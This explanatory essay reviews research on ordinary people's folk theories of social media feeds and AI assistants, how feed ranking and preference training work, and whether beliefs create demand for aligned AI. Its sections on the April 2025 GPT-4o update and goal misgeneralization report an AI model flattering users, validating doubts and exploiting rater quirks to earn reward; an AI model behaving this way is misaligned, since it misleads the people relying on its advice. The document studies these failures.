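# What ordinary people think algorithms are trying to do, and whether it makes them demand better-aligned AI

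## What is a folk theory of an algorithm, and what would demand for alignment look like?

A folk theory of an algorithm is a non-expert's informal explanation of how a computer system works and why it does what it does. Users of social media feeds and AI assistants rely on these explanations because companies disclose little about how these systems select posts or shape answers. Researchers in human-computer interaction, communication and psychology began collecting folk theories of feeds in the 2010s and have since turned to assistants such as ChatGPT. People's beliefs about what a system is trying to achieve may affect whether they look for a better one, or press companies and governments to provide it.

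Lena, a graduate student in New York City, formed a folk theory while scrolling through Facebook. Bucher (2016) reconstructs the episode in *The algorithmic imaginary* from a tweet and an email interview. Lena voted for the Democrats, but she had added most of her Facebook friends at high school in rural Texas, and most of what she saw came from people whose politics she opposed. The trending topics were celebrity gossip, and Facebook suggested that she "poke" an ex-boyfriend whose posts she had hidden. She concluded that the algorithm "must be incorrectly assessing my social networking desires".

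In that remark, she assumes that the software is trying to work out what she wants, and judges that it does so badly. Another user with the same feed might have decided that Facebook shows people posts that annoy them because annoyed people write comments. The two explanations call for different remedies. Lena tried to steer Facebook's suggestions by posting more about the Democrats and choosing what to interact with, which makes sense if the system is wrong about what she wants. Correcting that mistake would not help if Facebook shows her the posts because they annoy her.

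### Folk theories and mental models

Scholars do not agree on what a folk theory is. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) lists four definitions from anthropology, cognitive science and human-computer interaction. All four describe informal knowledge, but they differ on, for example, whether a folk theory has to be causal or intuitive. In the broad sense, a folk theory is any informal explanation of how a system works and why, even if it is vague, inconsistent or false.

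A folk theory may also be false and still be useful. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) describes people keeping or dropping a theory according to whether it helps them reach their goals. For example, a musician who believes that certain words get his posts shown to more people may benefit from using them even if they have no direct effect on ranking, provided his fans like them.

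A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which she uses to predict what the system will do. The idea comes from older research on people who operate machinery and software. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report for the US National Research Council, describes it as the user's understanding of what a system contains, how it works and why it works that way. The user can "run" the model to try out an action in her head before taking it. The model doesn't have to match how the system actually works. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls a person can master without understanding the thermodynamic cycle that cools it.

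Researchers have long disagreed about whether a mental model includes the system's purpose. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, define a mental model as including purpose, or "why a system exists", alongside the system's form, functioning, and present and future states. The National Research Council report leaves purpose out because such knowledge seems shallow and does not help anyone perform a task. Leaving it out was reasonable for the word processors of the time, whose users had little reason to wonder whose interests the program served, but it is poorly suited to a feed that a company fills on the user's behalf and earns money from. Folk theories do not exclude purpose. Popowski and colleagues note that they can include ideas about the builders' motives, such as a suspicion that the platform's goals conflict with the user's.

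Researchers usually draw out folk theories in interviews, though some have used surveys or public tweets. DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked about past posts and audiences, wrote on index cards every factor the participant thought might affect who saw a post, and had the participant arrange the cards to show how the platform worked. The interviewers stressed that there were no wrong answers, and when participants asked whether they were right, replied that they did not know. In *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) prompted 40 Facebook users with alternative displays of what the News Feed algorithm had selected, interviewing them before, during and after. Such methods capture people's reasoning in their own terms, but participants may make up a theory on the spot because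 someone has asked for one. The methods also do not establish whether the theory is true.

Researchers usually test people's mental models of an algorithm by asking them to predict what it will do. Popowski and colleagues showed each of 1,250 participants a set of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without describing the algorithm. The participants then saw pairs of new posts and judged which of the two the same algorithm would rank higher. The researchers could score every answer against the algorithm's actual ranking, and random guessing would be right about half the time.

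Someone can score well without understanding what a system is for. A user might learn that angry posts rise to the top without knowing whether the company wants anger or merely counts comments. Another might know that the company makes its money from advertising and still fail to guess which of two posts will rank higher. Checking a belief about purpose requires different evidence, and which evidence depends on what "purpose" means.

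### Engagement, proxies and alignment

Engagement means recorded user actions such as likes, comments, shares and time spent. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) limits the term to actions that people take in the normal course of using a platform and that its operators think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Most recommender systems, which select and order the content in feeds, score items largely by how likely the user is to take these actions.

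By that definition, engagement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, and it can be misleading. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people may reply to a post because it angers them, click on it only to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Time spent also overstates the satisfaction of slow readers. And a proxy tends to get worse once something depends on it, as when teachers start teaching to the test because their pupils face a decisive exam. Stray and colleagues cite this effect, known as Goodhart's law, as a reason to keep checking the gap between a metric and the value it stands for.

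Alignment is the degree to which what an AI system pursues matches what people intend and value. A system "pursues" the result that its behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances, which doesn't imply that it has wishes or awareness. Which people count is harder to define. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) frames the problem as matching a system's behaviour to the values of the principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. People disagree about who that party is for a feed. Stray and colleagues count users, content producers, platforms and even non-users among those a recommender affects. A feed could closely match its owner's intentions and still serve Lena badly, so a claim that a system is aligned is incomplete unless it specifies whose intentions and values the system matches.

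### Three meanings of "objective"

When people say what an algorithm is "trying to do", they may be describing any of three things. The company aim is what the company wants from the system, such as revenue, growth or satisfied customers. The training target is the measurable quantity that engineers build or train the system to increase, such as predicted comments or the approval of human raters. The learned goal is what the trained system actually pursues, which may differ from both.

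The gap between aim and target is the familiar one between a value and its proxy. The gap between target and learned goal is less intuitive, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with a video-game example. Researchers reward an agent if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the coin closely correlates with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to head for the end of the level. When reaching the end no longer means reaching the coin, the agent goes to the wrong place, even though the reward was correct throughout. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues use the title phrase for this failure, in which a system competently pursues an undesired goal that produced good results in training. A badly chosen target is a separate fault, called goal misspecification, and one system can have both.

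In 2018, the AI company DeepMind drew a similar distinction between the ideal specification (the designers' "wishes"), the design specification (the "blueprint") and the revealed specification (the "behaviour"), as Analytics India Magazine reported. The match is not exact, because a company's commercial aim may be narrower than anyone's ideal, and behaviour is only evidence of a learned goal, since several goals can produce the same behaviour.

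| Meaning of "objective" | A belief about it | Evidence that could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Company aim | "Facebook wants me to see more advertisements" | Business model, internal documents, decisions when aims conflict |
| Training target | "The feed ranks posts by how many comments they will get" | Code, technical documentation, disclosures by engineers |
| Learned goal | "The chatbot is out to please me" | Behaviour in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions |

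Whether Lena's remark was right depends on why Facebook showed her those posts. Suppose Facebook wanted her to enjoy her feed, if only because contented users come back, but its engineers trained the ranking system to predict reactions. Her belief that the system was there to serve her social wishes would then be roughly right about the company's aim but wrong about the training target. She would also be wrong to call the result a faulty assessment if the posts she disliked held her attention, because the system would have predicted her reactions well. Suppose instead that the system had learned a pattern that held for most users, such as that people respond to friends they have known for a long time, and misapplied it to someone who had moved away and changed. She would then be right that the system had made an error, but the error would not have come from the company's aim or the training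 target. Her feed would look the same in both cases, and she had no access to the evidence that would distinguish them.

The public record is fuller for a flattering chatbot. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The company began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the aim as helping users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the model was trained to do. Training makes responses more likely when they score well on a mix of reward signals, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened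 the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

A user who explained the flattery by saying "it learns from the thumbs-up button" would have been right about part of the training target. If she added that OpenAI had set out to make a flatterer, she would have contradicted the company's account of its aim, though that account is not conclusive because OpenAI is an interested party. "It wants to please me" fits the behaviour well, but the episode does not show that the model learned that goal. A model with a general tendency to please and one with a narrower habit of agreeing with upset people could have given her the same answer.

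### What would count as demand for alignment

Demand for alignment is what people say, choose or do politically to get systems that pursue users' or society's interests. People may state a preference, for instance by saying in a survey that they want an assistant to correct them when they are wrong. They may choose among products or settings, by switching to a less flattering assistant or turning off a personalized feed. Or they may apply political pressure, by voting, petitioning, joining a boycott or supporting a law. Someone who leaves a platform because her friends have left, or who wants AI regulated to protect her job, is not demanding alignment, because she is not asking for the system to pursue different ends.

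A respondent who asks for candour gives up nothing by asking, and may not enjoy candour when she gets it. But her behaviour is not a fully reliable guide to what she wants either. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that research has to distinguish between behaviour, preference and value, because clicks and views record what people do, often quickly and on impulse, and not necessarily what they would want on reflection. For example, OpenAI launched the sycophantic update partly because the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, despite the doubts of some expert testers. Product choices are also an imperfect guide because people can choose only among the products on offer, and a user whose friends are all on one network may stay there while disliking everything about its feed.

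Private choices also don't reveal what people would support as citizens. Economists have studied this difference outside technology. In a piece introducing a paper with the same title, *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, Lusk gives the example of a shopper who worries about hens and can buy cage-free eggs or vote to ban cages. For the paper, Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) asked more than 3,500 people about hypothetical causes to which they could give money, government support or both. Most chose a combination, so some people may vote for a cause but not pay for it, but we shouldn't assume they are typical.

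Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky (2021), in *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution*, found a sharper separation between giving and voting in an online experiment with groups of 4 and 200 people. People were less willing to give voluntarily in the larger group, but just as willing to vote for redistribution across the whole group. One plausible reason is that a single gift makes little difference in a large group, whereas a successful vote binds everyone. A person who quits a feed because she thinks it harms public debate is in much the same position as the lone giver. She gives up the feed and the debate goes on as before, so she might reasonably keep her account and vote for a law instead. Neither experiment concerned AI, so they don't show how far votes and purchases diverge for feeds and assistants, but they give reason to measure the two separately.

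### From belief to demand

Folk theories can produce demand for better-aligned AI only if several conditions hold. First, people must notice that a system is at work and have some belief about what it is for. In Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, some Facebook users thought posts were missing because their friends had chosen to exclude them. People who believe this would blame their friends rather than Facebook for the missing posts.

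Whether the belief is accurate is a separate question, and it needs checking against the company's aim, the training target and the learned goal in turn. A false belief can motivate people as strongly as a true one, but it may direct their demands at the wrong cause. A user who thinks an AI flatters her because the company wants subscriptions may call for limits on its business model, while one who blames the rating buttons may ask for a different training method. If the first user is mistaken, the company could meet all her demands and the AI could still flatter her.

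Beliefs about today's feeds can affect what people demand of more capable AI only if people apply them to other systems. A belief that is right about feeds can be wrong about another system. "It is built to keep me scrolling" may be a fair account of a feed, but an assistant trained on people's ratings of its answers has a different target, and its faults may be different. People could also see feeds and assistants as unrelated, and not apply their beliefs about one to the other.

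Finally, the belief has to change what people say, choose or press for. This is the hardest link to establish, because demand has other sources, such as a bad experience, alarming news or a general distrust of large companies. Distrust can also produce the belief, since people who already dislike a firm will readily assume its software has a bad purpose. A survey showing that suspicious users favour regulation therefore doesn't establish that their beliefs about the software are the reason. An experiment provides better evidence if it changes what people believe about a system's objective while keeping the system's behaviour the same, though only for the form of demand it measures.

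## What do feeds and assistants actually optimize for?

Most large social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT to write answers that human raters or users rate highly, or that models predict they would. Company staff decide which signals count and how much. Outsiders can check some of this for X (formerly Twitter), which has published much of its ranking code, but they can check far less for other feeds and for assistants.

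### How a feed ranks posts

Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube build their feeds in much the same way. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy compared the five platforms in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found that each selects candidate posts, ranks them, and assembles a feed from the ranked list.

The system first uses a fast, rough method to narrow the platform's posts to a few hundred candidates, because scoring every post for every user would take far too long, as Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). X describes two main pools of candidates in its code documentation (2026): recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from other accounts that a model matches to the user's past activity.

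A second model then predicts what the user would do with each candidate, largely from how similar people reacted to similar posts. X's documentation from May 2026 lists 15 predicted actions, including likes, replies, reposts, time spent on the post, blocks and reports. Past behaviour is the most important evidence. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even so, people are hard to predict. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

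Next, the system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15. These weights and the probabilities below are illustrative.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.01) | 0.25 |
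| B | 0.04 | 0.05 | (1 × 0.04) + (15 × 0.05) | 0.79 |

The user is more than twice as likely to like post A, but post B ranks first because she is more likely to comment on it. Post B's score is the same whether her comment would thank the author or insult him. A platform can partly correct for this by also predicting unwelcome reactions. X gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, so a post that is likely to provoke them ranks lower.

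Finally, the system adjusts and filters the ranking, then adds advertisements. X removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts, among others. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's AI-assisted walk-through of the code X released in August 2026, describes how X also stops one author from filling the feed: an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The software inserts advertisements last and may rearrange ordinary posts so that the advertisements appear only beside brand-safe material. Staff can also intervene. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy cite leaked TikTok documents on "heating", in which the company boosts chosen videos until they reach a certain number of views.

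Narayanan thinks online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus are almost certainly the result of a system optimized for clicks. Few people click on any advertisement, so a disgusting picture succeeds if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the people who leave the page at once don't count against it. The result can look deliberate, and because social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, a user might suppose that someone chose disgust to hook her. She would be mistaken about the company's aim, though she could accurately describe the training target as "whatever gets clicks".

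### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2010, Facebook ranked items in the feed with a simple formula that engineers set by hand. It multiplied a score for the user's closeness to the poster by a weight for the type of item, and favoured newer items. Machine learning later replaced the formula, and in 2018 Facebook introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions". Facebook said the goal was to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands.

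Narayanan pieced together how the metric worked from Facebook's public descriptions and from internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A model predicted the probability of each type of interaction, such as a like or a comment. The system multiplied these probabilities by weights that staff had set, added the results, and adjusted the total for the user's closeness to the poster. A model that predicts reactions should already have learned whether a user responds more to her friends, so Narayanan infers that Facebook used the closeness adjustment to deliberately work against its own engagement predictions, giving up some immediate engagement in the hope of long-term satisfaction, which the system could not measure.

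In 2019 Facebook realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content. Narayanan concludes that the 2018 ranking change had backfired, because posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach. The finding about viral posts alone does not prove this, since such posts might have spread under the old ranking too. But the mechanism is plausible, because people comment when they are angry and the metric rewarded comments.

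A user who believed at the time that Facebook wanted people to argue would have contradicted the company's stated goal, but that was probably not its only goal. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy point out that Facebook and X commonly charge advertisers for actions such as clicks, which makes active users valuable, while YouTube and TikTok typically charge by the view, which makes long sessions valuable. More comments would have suited both Facebook's business and its public promise to bring friends together, so we can't tell from the choice of metric which mattered more to the company.

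### What X has published, and what is missing

In early 2026, X was the only major social network that had open-sourced parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The researchers in that article thought the January release was of little use for understanding the platform. X's documentation from May gave the scoring formula without the weights. X added the weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like") (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site.

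| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

People soon divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note the next day to correct them. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a given viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who already have. A report is on average predicted to be more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so for a typical post, the chance of a report lowers the score by less than half as much as the chance of a like raises it.

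For the same reason, it is hard to infer X's priorities from the table. JOPR notes that, according to comments in the code, the weights also compensate for how often people take each action, since a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect. X may value a copied link more than a like, but the 40-fold difference in weight does not measure how much more.

The weights also go out of date. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a reply was worth 27 retweets when Twitter published its formula in 2023. In August 2026 it was worth five reposts. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model, reports that the weights had changed again by about the start of December. The penalty for "not interested" had grown to 55.72, but the weight of a like had grown faster, to 0.708, so the penalty fell from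 about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies. X says it no longer counts predicted replies to these posts, but one switch is missing from the public code, so the rule may not yet be in force. If it is, X has changed its target because authors had learned to exploit it, and users who had correctly worked out that replies help a post would now be partly wrong.

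According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release, X has not published the trained parameters of the live ranking model, the advertising auction, the method for compiling a user's history, or several cutoffs in the safety filters. Without the parameters, an outsider knows that a reply has a weight of 5 but not which posts the model predicts Lena will reply to. Those parameters contain whatever the model has learned about its audience, including any patterns that no one chose. The missing auction matters because it is the part of the system closest to X's revenue.

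Outsiders also have to trust that the published code is the code X uses. In a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said people could run some of the ranking systems themselves. But running the published code doesn't show whether X uses it to build feeds, and Slashdot readers replied that nobody outside the company could confirm that it does.

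Evidence about the other platforms is more indirect. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) compares five platforms using patents, academic papers, leaked design documents and company blog posts. These sources are enough to show that the platforms optimize for different things. TikTok uses time spent as a proxy for enjoyment. Because it shows one video at a time until the user swipes, it can measure exactly how long the user watches each one. YouTube combines predicted watch time with an estimate of how much the user will value the video. The belief that "the feed wants comments" therefore describes Facebook in 2018 much more accurately than it describes TikTok.

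In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets people decide how strongly their X feed should favour posts expressing values such as caring, achievement or novelty. A language model labels the values in each post, and the tool reorders the feed accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation (Kendall's tau) between the new order and X's own was 0.06, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. X's ranking was thus nearly unrelated to the values these people chose, rather than opposed to them. Some of the difference may be harmless, since a user can want to see a friend's holiday photographs whatever values the photographs express.

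### How developers train assistants

An assistant starts out as a language model that developers train to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large collection of text. This stage trains the model only to predict accurately, not to please or help anyone, so it will continue an insulting forum thread as readily as an encyclopedia article. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, which in OpenAI's case come from people or from existing models.

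Preference training follows. In its classic form, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number. They fit the numbers so that the difference between them predicts the raters' choices:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(reward A − reward B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. If raters pick a flattering answer over a more candid one 60% of the time, the flattering answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Raters may have picked it without wanting flattery, because they liked its warmer tone or missed a mistake that the candid answer avoided. The reward model is trained only on which answer they picked.

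A small advantage can have a large effect in the next stage, when developers adjust the assistant to earn higher rewards. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the standard penalty, fully optimized training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave the two answers equally often and β is 1, the trained assistant flatters 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose the flattering answer. If β is 0.1, it flatters about 98% of the time. Real training covers many kinds of question and mixes several rewards, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate how much any product flatters.

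Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look better without improving their answers. Other rewards, such as those for factual accuracy, can curb this tendency. Decisions about the finished product also affect sycophancy: whether the assistant remembers past conversations, what standing instructions (the "system prompt") the company gives it, and which candidate version the company releases.

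### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, it used user ratings both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. Thumbs ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The trial before release also relied on users' thumbs ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use. This trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because if people tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model would do well in both training and the trial.

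The company's other checks did not catch the sycophancy either. They covered areas such as mathematics, coding and safety, but none of the checks used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night staff changed the system prompt, expecting this to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

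Outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI published neither the weights of its reward signals nor a test of the same update without the ratings. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, it added that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It called this an early assessment.

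OpenAI's account also bears on the suspicion that ChatGPT is built to keep people using it. OpenAI said that it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety, its own guidelines and whether users like the answers when it chooses rewards, but it did not list time spent. But usage was part of the test before release, and a company can favour engagement by releasing whichever version people use most, even if it never trains a model to increase use. OpenAI did not disclose how much usage counted in its decision to release, so its account neither confirms nor rules out the suspicion.

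OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide to people's interests than a thumbs-up given seconds after reading an answer, but it is still a proxy. People can be satisfied for months with an assistant that never tells them they are wrong.

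## What do users think their feeds are trying to do?

Most people explain a feed by its inputs, saying it shows them more of what they click on or more from the friends they interact with. Some add that the company is making money from them, or that the software classifies them as a certain kind of person. Very few describe what the software is trained to optimize. A decade ago, many Facebook users did not know that software was selecting the posts they saw.

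### Do people know that software selects their posts?

*I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) describes interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. The interviewers asked each participant to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a public story, and to say whether it would appear in the participant's own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out of their feeds. If they missed a friend's post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

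Most of the 15 who did know about the filter had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much on Facebook to show it all. Only three had heard about it from other people or the news. Those who knew opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, against seven times for the rest, and all of them had tried to adjust their feeds. How long they had been on Facebook made no noticeable difference. The researchers concluded that people have to engage actively with a feed to discover the algorithm without outside help. But knowing about the filter could also make people more active, since it gives them more reason to look for the settings.

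The team then used a tool, FeedVis, to show participants everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had selected. One woman compared this to waking up in *The Matrix*. Seven people had assumed that certain friends never posted. Nineteen were dissatisfied or angry about what they had missed, and nine said it was not Facebook's place to choose for them. Yet 21 came to appreciate the filter during the session, often after seeing that it had spared them other people's birthday messages. When the researchers let them correct Facebook's choices, participants moved 43% of friends to a different level of prominence but switched only 17% of posts between "shown" and "hidden".

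Thirty people answered a follow-up email two to six months later. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and 21 had begun trying to influence it, for instance by sorting posts by date or liking more selectively. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt she had been lied to. Learning about the filter mostly led these people to manage their feeds rather than reject them. But FeedVis had shown them only which posts Facebook selected, not what it was selecting for.

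A survey from the same year suggests much wider awareness. Rader and Gray asked 464 Facebook users whether the feed showed them everything their friends posted. According to Bucher, 75% thought it did not and 8% thought it did. Part of the gap may come from the question, because asking people directly whether they see everything invites doubt. A person can also answer "no" because she is often offline, without suspecting that software filters her feed.

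People can also know that a feed is selected without understanding how. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Fortune (2018), 53% of adult American Facebook users said they did not understand well why some posts appeared and others did not. In another US survey, covered by Nieman Lab, 70.5% of Twitter users knew that algorithms determine which news stories appear on Facebook, compared with 54% of people who did not use Twitter.

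In 2025 the consumer group Euroconsumers surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. The Lisbon Council, a think tank that published the results, reports that 42% did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds, though they may still have known about them. Pranav Malhotra interviewed 30 urban Indians in 2024 for an article in *New Media & Society*, which the University of Michigan introduced in *Pranav Malhotra publishes new article on urban Indians’ beliefs about algorithms*. Malhotra did not use the word "algorithm" until the last set of questions, but most participants used it unprompted. Awareness has probably grown since 2015, but the later studies used different questions and participants, so they cannot show by how much.

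### Ten theories of the Facebook feed

While looking at FeedVis, participants tried to explain what they saw. The 2015 paper left these explanations for later work, and *First I “like” it, then I hide it* sorts them into ten folk theories. FeedVis had what the researchers call "seams", visible hints of how the automation works. Posts that Facebook had left out appeared in white among the blue ones it had shown, and a separate view sorted friends into "rarely shown", "sometimes shown" and "mostly shown". These hints let people develop theories quickly. The table follows Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”*, and the last column classifies each theory by its subject.

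| Folk theory | What people believed | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Interacting with a friend brings more of that friend's posts | The user's actions |
| Control panel | Hiding posts and changing settings shapes the feed | The user's actions |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people | Other users' reactions |
| Narcissus | People see more from those who resemble them, such as teammates | Similarity between users |
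| Format | Text, photos and videos reach audiences of different sizes | The post |
| Original content | A user's own photo travels further than a reshared one | The post |
| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly can crowd out others | How often friends post |
| Fresh blood | New friends appear more often | The age of the friendship |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing and unknowable | What Facebook knows about the user |
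| Randomness | Facebook picks some posts by chance | No criterion at all |

Eight of the ten theories are about which facts about users, friends and posts affect the ranking. The Eye of Providence theory comes closest to a belief that the system judges its users. One man saw friends' very liberal posts in his feed and concluded that Facebook had perceived his politics. None of the ten theories covers what Facebook gains from the feed or what its engineers train the system to increase. A participant with a format theory did say that "they" cut the audience for photos and videos, which implies that someone decided to, but he or she gave no motive in the quoted remark.

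The interview itself probably encouraged theories of this kind. One person suggested that a friend was in the "mostly shown" column because he had only recently added her on Facebook. That is a sensible answer to why she was in that column, but someone could give it without ever having wondered what the feed is for.

Participants drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel, when the researchers asked how they would take control of their feeds. Both involve things users can do themselves. A woman who wants to see her cousin's posts can like them or change a setting, but she can't make strangers like them, and if the feed picks posts at random, she can do nothing. Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to change their feeds. One participant said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

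### Feeling judged or hidden

People also react to what a feed seems to imply about them. Bucher coined the term "algorithmic imaginary" for the ways people imagine, perceive and experience algorithms, and what these imaginings make possible. It covers feelings as well as explanations. Kayla, a 23-year-old student in New York, had looked at nursery decorations for a baby shower and used dating apps. Facebook then suggested pregnancy apps and dating sites side by side. She tweeted that it seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight". Another user, Rachel, found that friends had disappeared from her feed and was angry that the algorithm "is trying to make decisions on my behalf".

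Bucher found her 25 participants by searching Twitter for phrases such as "Facebook algorithm", sometimes combined with "weird", "creepy" or "great", so they had all already posted about the algorithm. Some, like Kayla, were reacting to advertisements or suggested apps rather than the ranking of friends' posts. Their stories show how personal these beliefs can be, but not how common they are.

Some users believe that a platform hides people like them. In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American TikTok users who thought TikTok's algorithm suppressed content about marginalized groups, including people of colour, disabled people and LGBTQ+ people. The researchers call this the "identity strainer" theory. *You Belong to Gutters, Not Facebook or Twitter* (2026) documents similar complaints from Dalits, the people at the bottom of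 India's caste hierarchy, who say that algorithms, platform policies and other users help conceal Dalit history.

Users who believe that a feed suppresses posts by minorities could be right for several reasons. Managers might have told staff to limit certain posts, in which case suppression is one of the company's aims. The model might be trained to maximize predicted engagement, and rank a minority creator's post low because most viewers scroll past it. Or it might have learned to associate certain words or faces with a weak response, and rank the posts low even for viewers who would have welcomed them. A creator sees the same low view count in each case, so she may demand that managers reverse a policy that does not exist.

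### Beliefs about the company's aims

Researchers find more beliefs about purpose when they ask what algorithms do to people as well as how they select posts. In *Folk theories of algorithms*, Ytre-Arne and Moe (2020) analysed written answers from a representative 2019 survey of Norwegians and identified five theories. People saw algorithms as confining (they narrow what people see), practical (they help people find things), reductive (they reduce people to crude profiles), intangible (they are hard to grasp) or exploitative (they use people for someone else's gain). Only the last is clearly a belief about a company's aim. The others mostly describe what algorithms do or what living with them is like.

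Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, found all five again in interviews with 20 Instagram users, and added three more. Users thought the algorithm was controllable, meaning that they could influence it. They also thought it was representative, meaning that a feed reflects its owner's interests and identity, and they used other people's feeds as clues to what those people were like. Finally, they thought it was influential, meaning that it shapes what people perceive, believe and do, though a user can believe that Instagram has changed her opinions without believing that it was meant to.

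Several of Malhotra's Indian participants made claims about what their feeds were meant to do. One said "it's all designed to drive business to the owners", and another thought everything on the feed was there to get people to shop in the middle of the night. Others saw the feed as a service. Karan, for example, was glad that something else sifted through millions of posts for him. Many people held both views at once.

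The same contrast appears in much larger samples. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors for the Facebook feed and Twitter, then used statistical methods to see which metaphors went together in two further groups of about 1,500 people each. They found four folk theories, which saw the feed as a rational assistant, a transparent platform, an unwanted observer or a corporate black box. People who see an assistant and people who see a corporate black box disagree about whether the feed serves its users or its owner. But choosing a metaphor from a list takes less conviction than volunteering one, and a person might accept several.

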